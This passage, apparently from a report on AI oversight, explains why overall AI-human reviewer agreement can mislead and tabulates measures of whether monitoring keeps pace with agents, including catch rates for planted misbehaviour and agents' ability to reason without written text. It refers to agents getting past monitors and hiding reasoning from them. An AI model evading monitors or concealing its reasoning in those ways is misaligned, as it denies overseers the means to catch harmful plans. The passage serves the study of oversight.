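
The overall agreement rate between AI and human reviewers can also be misleading. If 1 percent of runs are bad, an AI reviewer that clears every run will agree with a perfectly accurate person 99 percent of the time. Developers would need to report agreement on the bad runs separately, and have people read some of the runs the AI cleared.

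| Measurement | Oversight is keeping pace if | Oversight is falling behind if | Does anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted misbehaviour | The catch rate holds steady or rises against newer agents, without more false alarms | Newer agents get past the best available monitors more often | In part: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, but their tests differ |
| Ability to reason without writing | It levels off, or other monitoring makes up for the lost text | It reaches the length of harmful plans before other methods can replace text | Yes: UK AISI, Redwood Research and OpenAI do, using different methods |
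| Share of activity reviewed | It stays close to 100 percent as use grows, and catch rates hold | Agents' work grows faster than review, or much of it stays outside monitoring | In general terms: OpenAI reports "every" run of certain kinds, and Anthropic "most" other internal agent use |
| Cost and time per investigation | A verified account of a similar incident takes less money and expert time | Costs rise, or investigators leave more questions open | For single cases, such as the Hugging Face inquiry, but not as a comparable series |
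| Agreement between AI and human reviewers | It stays high on serious cases, and people find few that the AI missed | It falls as work gets harder, or people can no longer judge who is right | Not as a regular series; Davies and Bearman would require human calibration for readability scores |
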